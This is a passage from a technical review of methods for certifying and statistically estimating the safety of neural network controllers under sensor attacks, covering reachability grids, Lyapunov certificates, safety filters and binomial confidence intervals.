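If the largest input was 20, as in *Cocktail*, an error of 0.27 amounts to 5.4 units of input. Over a time step of 0.05, that can change the velocity by 0.27, more than five times the real disturbance of 0.05. With three polynomials, the effect is still about twice the real disturbance.

To find the invariant set, a program searches for a polynomial v that is positive everywhere outside the safe region and never increases from one step to the next, whatever the disturbance. A system that starts where v is zero or negative then stays there, and so stays in the safe region. Among the polynomials that meet both conditions, the program looks for one with a low average value, which tends to make the invariant set large.

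Checking directly that a polynomial is never negative is hard, so the program tries to write it as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. This turns the search into a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve reliably when it is small. But the problem grows quickly. If v has degree 4, the condition that v never increases leads to polynomials of degree 24 when the controller's approximation has degree 3 in each state variable, and degree 56 when it has degree 7. Wang and colleagues therefore name systems with many state variables as the main limitation of their method.

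A simple way to include sensor errors is to treat their effect on the command as another disturbance. As calculated earlier, errors of up to 0.2 in each reading can change the command by up to 2.1 for the robust student and 5.8 for the plain one, if the published Lipschitz constants are valid. That could change the oscillator's velocity by up to 0.11 and 0.29 per step, respectively. In the 2020 analysis, which used a different network, an approximation error equivalent to about 0.27 per step was enough to leave the invariant set empty. A more careful analysis would track how the command depends on the error, but it would take more computation.

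### Why the Lipschitz constant matters

The cost of this method depends heavily on the network's Lipschitz constant L, its sensitivity to changes in the reading. For a box with n coordinates whose longest side is W, Huang and colleagues use the error bound

ε = (L/2) · W · √(1/m₁ + … + 1/mₙ),

where mⱼ is the polynomial's degree in coordinate j. Doubling L doubles the bound. Halving the box compensates for this, but so does quadrupling every degree, which is far more expensive.

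This formula is often pessimistic, so they also measure the error at the centers of many small cells and use L to limit how much larger it could be between them. To limit this extra allowance to δ, the number of cells along a side of length W has to be at least

LW√n / δ.

For the oscillator, W is 4 and n is 2. If δ is 0.1, the robust student with L = 7.6 needs 430 cells per side, or about 185,000 in all. The plain student with L = 20.5 needs 1,160 per side, or about 1.3 million in all. The total grows with Lⁿ, so a large L increases it more in a system with more state variables.

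The timings in *Cocktail* are consistent with this. Computing an invariant set for the oscillator took about 32 minutes with the robust student and about 11 hours with the plain one. On the third system, Wang and colleagues tried to verify 15 control steps from one small box of starting states. The analysis proved the robust student safe within minutes. For the plain student, the program crashed with a memory error after 12 reachable sets, even though the two students' constants, 7.1 and 12.1, were not very far apart.

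Huang and colleagues report a larger contrast on a cart-pole. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 874.5, the error bound became too large to use by step 10. They trained a second network to imitate the first while penalizing a large Lipschitz constant. Its constant was 14.7, and the analysis stayed much tighter. But the second network also had a different number and arrangement of neurons, so the smaller constant may not explain the whole improvement.

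All these constants are upper limits. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer, and Froese and colleagues show that with more layers even an approximate value is hard to compute. Wang and colleagues multiply the limits for the individual layers, which can overstate the constant. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs zero, so its true constant is 0, but multiplying the layers' limits gives 2.

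A small constant also doesn't make a controller safe. A controller that always outputs zero has a constant of 0 and is easy to analyze, but it applies no control. In *Cocktail*, the polynomial expert for the third system had by far the smallest published constant, 0.72, and the lowest safe control rate of the six controllers.

### From one verdict to a rate

Proving that one box of starting states is safe does not give a rate. Wang and colleagues verified the third system from a box measuring 0.005 by 0.005 by 0.01. The initial set has a volume of 1, so covering it would take four million such boxes. At one minute per box, that would take more than seven years, and the proof would cover only 15 of the 100 steps and assume correct sensor readings. Larger boxes might work in easy parts of the initial set, but boxes near the boundary between safe and unsafe starts may have to be small.

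Counting the inputs that lead a network to a forbidden output is harder than deciding whether any exist, even for a single pass through the network. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) define the *violation rate* as the share of inputs that lead to a forbidden output, and prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that computing it is #P-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions, whereas an NP problem requires only deciding whether a solution exists.

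Marzari and colleagues' exact method uses a verifier to check whether any input in a box violates the condition and whether any input satisfies it. If both are true, the method cuts the box in half and checks each half the same way. It ends with boxes in which either all inputs satisfy the condition or all violate it. In a small example with two inputs, it found that 8,951 of 10,201 grid points were violations, a rate of 87.7%. Marzari and colleagues report that the method can't handle even moderately large networks.

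Most of the computation is at the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. If each side of the initial set is divided into 100 parts and the boundary is flat and cuts straight across, it passes through 100 cells in two dimensions, 10,000 in three and a million in four. These cells make up 1% of the initial set each time, so each extra dimension requires 100 times as many cells to leave the same share undecided.

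When the sensors are under attack, the certified rate may stay below the worst-case rate however finely the initial set is split. If the readings are correct and there is no disturbance, finer cells can bring the certified rate ever closer to the true rate over a fixed horizon, except in borderline cases. But an attack can add new errors at every step, and then even the over-approximation of a trajectory from a single point can extend outside the safe region.

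### Not proved safe, but not unsafe either

Starting states may be safe even when a proof fails. If the safe region in the one-variable example runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and the initial set from −0.12 to 0.12, the separate bounds reach 0.509 after two steps, which is outside the safe region. A tool that treats the initial set as one box therefore can't prove any of it safe, so the certified rate is zero even though the worst-case rate is 100%.

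The empty invariant set from 2020 came from the approximation, since the same controller had a sizable invariant set once Wang and colleagues used three polynomials instead of one. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' table lists "No" under their own method for two controllers meant to bring a system with four state variables to a goal. Another tool, Verisig, proved in about 35 seconds each that both controllers succeed.

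Proving that a start is unsafe requires positive evidence, such as an attack that makes the system fail. A calculation can also prove many starts unsafe at once. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish states that *must* reach a given set from states that *may* reach it under some perturbation. In the worst case, a start is unsafe if it may reach an unsafe state. Any start outside an over-approximation of the unsafe starts is safe, and any start inside an under-approximation is unsafe. Starts between the two remain undecided. If a tool proves 70% of the initial set safe and 5% unsafe, the worst-case rate lies between 70% and 95%.

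*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) also treats proof and disproof separately. Its program checks whether a proposed set is invariant. Checking the network and its environment together took more than an hour for every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. Splitting the proof into one condition for the network and another for the environment cut this to seconds, even with two layers of 1,024. The split works only if the intermediate result keeps the connection between the network's input and output, which separate bounds lose. When the program can't complete the proof, it looks for states in the set from which the system is certain to leave it. If that fails too, it divides the set further. This could go on forever, although it always ended in the paper's tests. A disproof shows only that the proposed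 set is not invariant, since the system can leave that set and still be in the safe region.

A comparison of certified rates can therefore favor the controller that is easier to analyze over the one that is safer. In *Cocktail*, the plain student's invariant set for the oscillator was more conservative than the other student's, even though Wang and colleagues used higher-degree polynomials and took about 20 times as long to compute it. They attribute this to a slightly larger approximation error. In simulation with correct readings, the two students were about equally safe.

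## How much of the rate can formal methods now establish?

For systems with two or three state variables, formal methods can now establish much of the worst-case rate. In 2021, Wang and colleagues used simulation instead because they could not get tight enough bounds in a reasonable time. In 2025, a different method took about half a minute to bound the set of unsafe starting states for a neural network controller with faulty sensors. For systems with more state variables, proofs still tend to cover only very small sets of starting states, and many of the newest proofs leave out sensor errors.

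### Solving for the worst case on a grid

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* works out, for every state, how much harm an adversary could do from there. Let h(s) again be positive outside the safe region and zero or negative inside it. Define

V₀(s) = h(s)

Vₙ(s) = max( h(s), max over allowed d of Vₙ₋₁(f(s, k(s + d))) ).

Vₙ(s) is the largest h that the attacker can force within n steps from state s. A starting state is safe over T steps if V_T is zero or less there, and the worst-case rate is the share of the initial set where this holds. The attacker's planning problem on the four-place track had the same form, but its values were only 0 and 1, while V here measures a margin. A computer stores V at grid points and interpolates between them, which works much better for a gradually changing margin than for a jump from 0 to 1.

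Engineers usually use this method to find the best command against a disturbance, assuming that the controller knows the true state, but faulty sensors make that assumption false. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem in their framework, RoVer-CoRe, by fixing the controller in advance. The controller, the sensors and the system it controls then act as a single system with two inputs, the sensor error and the disturbance, both of which the adversary chooses.

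In continuous time, the recursion becomes a differential equation. At each grid point, the program has to find how fast the attacker can make V rise:

max over allowed d of ∇V(s) · f(s, k(s + d)),

where f now stands for the state's rate of change. If k is a simple formula, the program can find this maximum exactly. If k is a neural network, a verifier called α,β-CROWN first bounds the commands that could result from any allowed reading at that grid point. The program then lets the attacker choose any command in that range. This makes the attacker at least as strong as a real one, so the starts that pass are safe and their share is a certified rate.

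This calculation also uses a range of commands, but a different one for each state. This avoids the problem caused by bounding the state and command separately in the earlier one-variable example, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) with u = −0.6(x + d), where the limit on x rose from 0.12 to 0.264 in one step. At the single state x = 0.12, the reading is between 0.02 and 0.22, so the command is between −0.132 and −0.012. The next x is then between 0 and 0.12, which is the exact range.

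### An aircraft and a rover

In the first test of RoVer-CoRe, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s along a runway 20 meters wide. A neural network estimates its distance from the centerline and its heading from camera images, and a formula with two adjustable gains turns these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and tried perturbation bounds that contained different shares of them. For an aircraft that starts on the centerline and points straight ahead, they could prove safety for 20 seconds with bounds that contained up to 99.68% of the observed errors.

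That figure describes errors and applies to one start, so it is not a safe control rate. The proof also doesn't cover the other 0.32% of errors. If the camera supplied ten images per second, a 20-second run would use 200 images, and an average of about 0.6 would have an error beyond the bound. One such error would not necessarily send the aircraft off the runway.

The same calculation can help choose the gains. With a bound that contained 99.7% of the errors, the original gains were no longer safe, but some others were. Too high a gain on the distance estimate made the aircraft overcorrect, while too high a gain on the heading estimate let it drift off the runway when it appeared to point straight ahead.

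The second test case was a rover that drives around obstacles at night. With its headlights off, the error in its position estimate can grow by 0.1 meters per second in each direction, and the error in its heading by 0.02 radians per second. Lin and colleagues analyzed 5 seconds of driving under two controllers, a planner that chooses commands by predicting their results and a neural network trained to imitate it. Bounding the network's commands at 100 million combinations of state and time took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU), and solving for V took about 20 seconds. The network's unsafe set was larger than the planner's, partly because it imitated the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its commands were loose.

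Lin and colleagues also tested the planner with random errors, running 10,000 trials from each grid state. These trials missed many unsafe states because random errors rarely form the sequences that lead to collisions. The results had settled after about a tenth of the trials, so running more would have made little difference. RoVer-CoRe could calculate the attacker's best choice exactly for the planner, so it also produced sequences of errors that led to collisions.

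The results also show how long the rover can safely drive in the dark. For each state, Lin and colleagues calculated the earliest time the growing error could bring the rover to a point from which it would crash even with perfect readings. Switching on the headlights before then keeps it safe.

### From unsafe volumes to a certified rate

Lin and colleagues also used a simpler problem to compare RoVer-CoRe with NNV, an established tool that encloses the reachable states in simple shapes. A rover moves at 1 m/s in a 20 by 10 meter area with one round obstacle of radius 1 meter. The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The attacker can shift each position reading by up to 0.5 meters and the heading by up to 0.1 radians.

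The reported volume of the unsafe set was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large with NNV as with the other tool. These volumes can be converted into certified rates. With all headings included, the states fill a box with a volume of 20 × 10 × 2π, or about 1,257. The rates in the table are calculated with this whole box as the initial set, on the assumption that both tools' unsafe sets lie inside it.

| Horizon | Unsafe volume, RoVer-CoRe | Unsafe volume, NNV | Certified rate, RoVer-CoRe | Certified rate, NNV | Certified by distance alone |
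|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 97.8% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| 1 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 96.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 95.4% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| 2 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 93.4% | 79.2% | 85.9% |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 90.8% | 70.9% | 80.8% |

The last column can be computed without a verification tool. In 2.5 seconds the rover travels 2.5 meters, so it can't hit the obstacle if it starts more than 3.5 meters from the obstacle's center, whatever its controller does. At every horizon, this distance bound certifies more starts than NNV does. NNV loses precision at each step because of the wrapping effect. A more precise setting reduced the ratio from 2.4 to 2.0 at 1 second, but the computation became intractable beyond that.

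Most of the starts in RoVer-CoRe's certified 90.8% are also too far from the obstacle to collide. Of the starts that are outside the obstacle but close enough to reach it, RoVer-CoRe certifies about 57%. The others may be unsafe, or the bounds on the network's commands may be too loose to prove them safe.

Even so, this is a certified rate for a neural network controller under sensor attack, which *Cocktail* did not provide for any system. Bounding the network took about 17 seconds and solving for V took 10 seconds on a GPU. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.

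### The limits of the grid

Grid size is the main obstacle to using this method on larger systems. With 100 points along each axis, three state variables need a million points, four need 100 million and six need a trillion. Storing a trillion values of V at four bytes each would take four terabytes.

A grid can also miss an obstacle that lies between its points. The rover's grid points are about 0.2 meters apart. If a pole with a radius of 0.05 meters stands halfway between two of them, both points are 0.05 meters from its surface. Both therefore have a safe margin, and interpolation makes the space between them look safe too. The obstacle in the comparison was 2 meters across, so the grid could not miss it, but the edge of the computed safe set is still approximate.

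Lin and colleagues describe their results as formal guarantees. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, argue that grid-based methods of this kind give no formal guarantee, because the size of the discretization error is unknown. By this stricter standard, the certified rates in the table hold only up to that unknown error.

### Certificates that need only one step

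Another approach is to prove something about a single step that then holds for all time. Suppose we have a function v and a level ρ such that

v(f(s, k(s + d))) ≤ ρ for every s with v(s) ≤ ρ and every allowed d.

The states with v(s) ≤ ρ then form an invariant set. If this set lies in the safe region, the share of the initial set it covers is a certified rate. A *Lyapunov function* meets the stronger condition that its value falls at every step, so the system also approaches its target.

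In 2020 and 2021, Wang and colleagues replaced the controller with polynomials and then looked for a polynomial v. Newer methods often train a neural network as v, then check the condition with the verifier α,β-CROWN, which works on the actual equations of the controller, the system and v together.

Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial how the verifier does this. The user writes the condition as F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. The verifier finds a linear function that is never above F in the box and calculates that function's lowest value, which is always at a corner. If that value is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. If not, the verifier splits the box and tries again on each part, a procedure called *branch and bound*. A GPU can process tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once.

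A good linear bound can save a lot of splitting. Let F(x) = x² − x + 0.3 for x between 0 and 1. Bounding each term separately gives a lower limit of 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is too low to prove that F is positive. This method would need to split the range into 21 equal pieces to prove it. But x² is never less than x − 0.25, because the difference is (x − 0.5)². Replacing x² with x − 0.25 gives F(x) ≥ 0.05 over the whole range, without splitting.

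Sensor errors could enter such a condition as extra inputs, which would double the number of inputs if every coordinate of the reading could be wrong. The results below instead address disturbances to the system itself.

### A region 78 times larger

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) certified a pendulum that a motor holds upright. The pendulum has two state variables, and the controller is a small network with eight neurons and two memory variables. A disturbance can change the torque by up to a tenth of the motor's maximum.

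Their baseline was an older method based on matrix inequalities. It replaces each nonlinear part of the system, such as the sine of the pendulum's angle, with a wedge between two straight lines. This makes the calculation very fast but loses a lot of information. They then changed one thing at a time.

| Method | Controller | Certificate | Certified area | Compared with baseline | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
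| Matrix inequalities | original | original | 0.16 | 1 | 2 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN | original | original | 8.2 | 51 times | 9 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN | original | retrained | 10.8 | 67.5 times | 36 minutes |
| α,β-CROWN | retrained | retrained | 12.5 | 78 times | 32 minutes |

Most of the 78-fold increase therefore came from checking the same controller and the same certificate with a better tool. Retraining the certificate added 32%, and retraining the controller as well added another 16%. The ratio is also large because the baseline was weak. In a second test, where the torque could differ from the commanded value by up to 25%, the baseline certified an area of 0.80 and the best result was 8.1, only ten times as large.

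These areas are not yet certified rates, because Junnarkar and colleagues don't divide them by the area of an initial set. The areas also include every pendulum state certified for at least one setting of the controller's memory. If the memory always starts at zero, the certified area could be smaller. But the first test also required a limit on how strongly the disturbance affects the pendulum, so a certificate for safety alone might cover a larger area.

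For the retrained controller and certificate, a gradient search found violations once the region's area exceeded 13.1. The largest valid region for that certificate therefore has an area between 12.5 and 13.1. A different certificate might prove more starting states safe.

Serry and colleagues certified regions for four systems with two or three state variables, including a simplified power system and a rod on a pivot. In each system, the disturbance was an uncertain parameter that could change at every step. The certificates were neural networks with two layers of 20 or 30 neurons, and checking each one under the full disturbance took between 20 and 43 seconds. None of the systems had a neural network controller. For three of the systems, they also trained certificates as if there were no disturbance. Two of these three certificates failed when the check included the disturbance, although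 simple ellipses passed the same check for those systems. A check can therefore fail because the certificate is poor rather than because the system is unsafe.

### A certificate for random noise

A similar certificate can bound the noisy rate. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, consider systems with random disturbances and a function v that is never negative. If v does not increase on average anywhere in the region where v(s) < c, then a system that starts at s₀ in this region stays there forever with a probability of at least

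1 − v(s₀)/c.

Averaging this bound over the initial set gives a lower bound on the noisy rate, but that lower bound can be weak. Suppose v is a quadratic function of n state variables and the initial set is the whole certified region. The average is then 2/(n + 2), which is 50% for two variables and 25% for six, however small the noise is. The bound is much higher for starts near the center. If v(s₀) is 1% of c, it is 99%.

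The theory also assumes that the noise acts on the system and disappears when the system reaches its target. Ordinary sensor noise does not disappear, so this certificate would not apply to the noise tests in *Cocktail* without changes.

### More state variables, smaller initial sets

Akinwande and colleagues verified systems with up to six state variables. Their strategy, FABRIC, calculates forward from the initial set for most of the horizon and backward from the unsafe states for the last few steps. The system is safe if the forward set never includes an unsafe state and, where the two calculations meet, includes no state that could still lead to one. The backward calculation replaces the last forward steps, which can take the most computation.

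| System | State variables | Network | Steps | Forward only | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 3 layers of 50 to 200 neurons | 20 | 2 to 3 seconds | 6 to 9 seconds |
| Car | 4 | 1 layer of 250 to 1,000 neurons | 50 | 19 to 49 minutes | 4 to 7 minutes |
| Aircraft | 6 | 3 layers of 32 to 128 neurons | 10 | 97 to 120 minutes | 58 to 70 minutes |

The table shows how long it took to prove that a system avoids its unsafe states. The car had a tiny disturbance in its acceleration, and the other two systems had none. None of the tests included sensor errors.

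All three systems come from the ARCH Competition, which compares verification tools on shared problems, though Akinwande and colleagues trained their own controllers. Each problem requires a yes-or-no verdict on one small set of starting states. Covering the aircraft's entire operating region would take about 590 million sets of that size, so a tool can solve such a benchmark without providing a useful certified rate.

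The backward calculation comes closer to a rate because it encloses all the states that could lead to danger. For the aircraft, five backward steps gave a box with a volume of 125, or 0.02% of the operating region, compared with 373,000, or 63%, for an earlier tool. But the unsafe box itself has a volume of only about 0.0004, so most of the region was never likely to be in danger, and five steps cover only half a second.

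### Checking safety while the system runs

GUARDIAN (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) does part of the proof while the system is in use. It is a *safety filter*, a program that checks each command before the system carries it out and replaces it if necessary. It is meant for systems where a neural network estimates the state from camera images or other measurements that an attacker may have altered.

At each step, a verifier calculates every estimate that the network could have produced from the true measurement, given the limit on the attack. Adding a margin for the network's ordinary errors gives a box that must contain the true state. The filter then uses a Hamilton-Jacobi value function to check whether the proposed command is safe for every state in the box. If it isn't, the filter chooses the command with the best worst-case result.

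In a test with a taxiing aircraft, an attacker who altered images of 8 by 16 pixels drove the aircraft off the runway, but it stayed on when protected by GUARDIAN. At one point, the box of possible states extended beyond the runway's edge, but a full right turn was the correct response for every state near that edge. Each step took about 0.03 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor, well within the 0.1 seconds between commands. In another test, with four state variables and an estimator with two layers of 256 neurons, a step took about 0.004 seconds.

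The guarantee requires one direction of control that helps every endangered state in the box. The cart on the four-place track doesn't meet this condition, because a reading of 3 can come from either end of the track and no single command is safe at both.

If the condition holds at every step, a system with GUARDIAN stays safe from every starting state that a perfect controller with correct readings could keep safe. This would be the highest possible worst-case rate. But part of the condition depends on how strongly an attack could affect each new measurement, so Rober and colleagues can check that part only while the system is running. This means GUARDIAN doesn't provide a certified rate in advance.

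| Work | Most relevant test | State variables | Horizon | Perturbation | Certified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | rover with one obstacle | 3 | 2.5 s | sensor errors | 90.8%, up to grid error |
| Junnarkar and colleagues | pendulum | 2, plus 2 in the controller | unlimited | torque disturbance | area only |
| Serry and colleagues | rod on a pivot | 3 | unlimited | changing parameter | region only |
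| Akinwande and colleagues | aircraft attitude | 6 | 1 s | none | no, one small set |
| Rober and colleagues | taxiing aircraft | 3 | unlimited if its conditions hold | attacked images | not in advance |

### What it would take to certify the 2021 systems

None of these works tested the three systems in *Cocktail*, but the rover's timings suggest that a certified rate under sensor attack could now be computed for all three. A grid for the oscillator with 1,000 points along each axis would have a million points, the same number as in the rover's 27-second calculation. Even if the oscillator's calculation took a hundred times as long, it would finish in 45 minutes. The grid would also be fine enough to give a useful rate. If the boundary between safe and unsafe starts were as long as the perimeter of the square, it would pass through only about 0.4% of the cells.

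With 100 points along each axis, the third system would need a grid of a million points, and the cartpole 100 million. The rover with its headlights off already required that many network bounds, which took half an hour. The grid method should also handle controllers that switch between two experts, because it needs only the range of possible commands at each state and doesn't require the command to change smoothly.

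The certified rates could still be low. The plain students respond strongly to small changes in the reading, so the range of possible commands at each state would be wide. A low certified rate could then mean either that the controller was fragile or that the bounds were loose, although attacks and simulations could help settle the undecided starts.

Repeating the 2021 tests would also require details that *Cocktail* omits, including a perturbation bound for the cartpole's unlimited velocities and the safe region actually used to simulate the third system.

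## How accurate is an estimate from a few hundred simulations?

The published safe control rates for the three 2021 systems all come from simulation, with 500 random starts per test. Each estimate can be off because of which starts were drawn, and that error is easy to calculate. Other errors, such as those from a short horizon or an inaccurate simulator, are harder to measure, and running more simulations doesn't reduce them.

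### Counting safe runs

The method has four steps.

1. Draw N starts independently at random from the initial set.
2. Simulate the system from each start up to the horizon, with the chosen noise or attack.
3. Count the runs that never leave the safe region. Call this number M.
4. Report M/N as the estimated rate.

Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, set out nearly the same steps for basin stability. Each run is safe with the same probability p, which is the true rate, and no run affects another. M therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The typical error of M/N, its *standard error*, is

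√( p(1 − p) / N ).

With 500 starts, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points at a rate of 98.8% and about 1 point at 95.2%. Halving it requires four times as many starts.

The formula doesn't include the number of state variables, so 500 random starts give as accurate an estimate for a system with six variables as for the oscillator with two, whereas a grid needs more points with every added variable. Schultz and colleagues point out that this is possible because the method measures only the size of the set and gives almost no information about its shape. A single run may still take longer in a larger system.

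The method also works for any controller that a computer can run, including the mixtures and switching programs that the verification tools of 2021 could not analyze. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to controllers that a vendor supplies only as a remote service. The tester sends a state and receives a command, without ever seeing the network.

If the test includes an attack, p is the safe control rate under that attack. If the attack is weak, p can be far above the worst-case rate, no matter how many starting states the tester uses.

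### From a count to an interval

The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. It is unreliable for rates near 100%, which most good controllers have. If all 500 runs are safe, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. If the true rate is 99.8%, this will happen in about 37% of tests, so the interval will miss the true rate at least that often, rather than the intended 5% of the time.

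The *Clopper-Pearson interval* avoids this by working directly with the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the rate at which M or more safe runs would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which M or fewer would. In a formula, the interval is

[ B(0.025; M, N − M + 1), B(0.975; M + 1, N − M) ],

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. If M = N, the upper end is 1. Whatever the true rate, at least 95% of such intervals contain it.

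*Hoeffding's inequality* gives a simpler guarantee. To keep the error within e with a probability of at least 1 − a, it is enough to run

N = ln(2/a) / (2e²)

simulations. An error of 1 point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that the Clopper-Pearson interval needs at most 9,701 for the same precision, and fewer if the rate is near 0 or 1. They recommend it over Hoeffding for estimating probabilities.

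| Safe runs out of 500 | Estimate | Textbook interval | Clopper-Pearson interval | Hoeffding interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 100% only | 99.3–100% | 93.9–100% |
| 494 | 98.8% | 97.8–99.8% | 97.4–99.6% | 92.7–100% |
| 492 | 98.4% | 97.3–99.5% | 96.9–99.3% | 92.3–100% |
| 476 | 95.2% | 93.3–97.1% | 92.9–96.9% | 89.1–100% |

The last three rows are the oscillator results from *Cocktail*: the robust student in every condition, the plain student with correct readings or noise, and the plain student under attack.

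Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for scores that are not yes or no, because it holds for any quantity with known limits. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the share of time steps at which a safety filter accepts a neural network's plan. With 3,000 runs, the error is at most 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

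A tester also has to choose N in advance. If the tester instead keeps simulating until the interval is narrow enough, the test tends to stop when the estimate is too high, because a lucky streak of safe runs both raises the estimate and narrows the interval. Budde and colleagues surveyed ten tools that stop at a precision chosen by the user, and only two used a method with a valid guarantee by default.

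GS and colleagues accept a controller only if the upper limit of the interval for its failure rate is at most 5%. A run counts as a failure if the controller doesn't finish the task or commits too many safety violations. One controller for a simulated car failed in 460 of 10,000 runs, or 4.6%, but they rejected it because the upper limit was 5.1%.

### Which published differences survive

The intervals for two controllers can overlap even when their true rates differ. On the cartpole under attack, for example, the intervals are about 89.5% to 94.4% for the plain student and 93.9% to 97.5% for the robust student, so they overlap slightly. A direct test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both controllers had the same true rate. This probability is the *p-value*, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

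The right test for comparing two controllers depends on whether they ran from the same starts. If each had its own random sample, *Fisher's exact test* compares the two totals. If both ran from the same starts, the tester can ignore every start where the outcomes agree, because those starts show no difference between the controllers. The difference between the two rates is (b − c)/N, where b is the number of starts where only the first controller fails, c is the number where only the second fails, and N is the total number of starts, as *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) defines it for matched simulator runs. If the controllers are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. The exact *McNemar test* therefore gives the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b to c.

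Testing both controllers from the same starts keeps chance differences between samples out of the comparison. If one controller's sample contains ten impossible starts and the other's contains four, the first looks worse even if the two are equally good. With shared starts, both controllers fail from the same impossible ones, so those failures don't change the difference between their safe control rates.

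Wang and colleagues' description suggests they used the same 500 starts throughout, but their tables give only totals. The p-value of the paired test depends on how many starts both students failed from, so the totals only set limits on it. The p-value is lowest if the other student also failed from every start where the better one failed, and highest if they never failed from the same start.

| System and condition | Failures, plain student | Failures, robust student | p-value, separate starts | p-value, same starts |
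|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, attack | 24 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.00001 to 0.001 |
| Oscillator, noise | 8 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Third system, attack | 42 | 9 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Third system, noise | 20 | 6 | 0.009 | 0.0001 to 0.009 |
| Cartpole, attack | 39 | 20 | 0.015 | 0.000004 to 0.018 |
| Cartpole, noise | 18 | 8 | 0.07 | 0.002 to 0.08 |

All three differences under attack are significant on either test. On the oscillator, the true p-value is probably near the low end, because a few starts are impossible for any controller. The cartpole difference under noise may or may not be significant. Without perturbations, the small differences on the oscillator and the cartpole could not be significant, no matter how the failures overlapped.

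Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. To compensate, the *Holm correction* multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Four of the six separate-starts differences in the table remain significant after this correction. If the three comparisons without perturbations are included, only two remain significant, those for attacks on the oscillator and the third system. The analyst therefore has to decide which tests belong together before seeing the results. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) follows this rule when comparing software agents.

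The mixture clearly outperforms the experts by a large margin. On the third system, however, it failed 9 times and the older switching method failed 16 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A difference of 11 successes in 100 paired trials can still be uncertain. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) compared a slow and a fast way of computing a real robot's movements, in 100 matched trials per task. With one model, the robot closed an oven door in 92 trials using the slow method and 75 using the fast one, a significant difference after a Holm correction. It opened the door in 20 trials using the slow method and 31 using the fast one, but that difference was not significant after the correction.

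To support a claim that two controllers are equally good, Sujit and colleagues require the 90% interval for the difference between them to lie entirely within 3 points of zero, because a result that isn't significant doesn't prove they are equal. The oscillator's two students pass this test when their readings are correct. Even if the students had separate starts, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 1.6 points.

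Detecting a small difference between good controllers takes many more starts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 98% and 99%, a tester needs about 2,300 separate starts for each controller. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to estimate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials each.

### The cost of rare failures

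If a controller fails with probability f, the chance that N runs are all safe is (1 − f)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/N. After 500 safe runs out of 500, the controller may still fail from 0.6% of starts. (The interval in the earlier table allows 0.7%, because it reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction.)

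Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A test planned to allow one failure needs about 47,000. For the oscillator, 30,000 runs of 100 steps add up to three million steps, which is practical to simulate, but most physical tests can't be repeated that many times. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes a protocol of 50 trials per task on real hardware. A controller that passes all 50 could still have a failure rate as high as 5.8%.

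Measuring a rare failure rate is even harder than ruling one out. A table of error margins in *Basins of attraction in forced systems with time-varying dissipation* (Wright, Deane and colleagues, 2014) shows that with 10,000 starts, an estimate of 99.5% has a margin of about 0.14 percentage points. The same margin applies to the remaining 0.5% and is more than a quarter of that value. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, estimating it with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 100,000 runs.

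### Reused starts and lucky networks

The binomial calculation assumes that the tester chose the controller before drawing the starts. Suppose a team trains 20 controllers, each with a true rate of 97%, tests each from 500 starts and publishes the best result. A typical controller fails from 15 starts, but the best of the 20 typically fails from about eight. The team would report 98.4% for a controller that is no better than the others.

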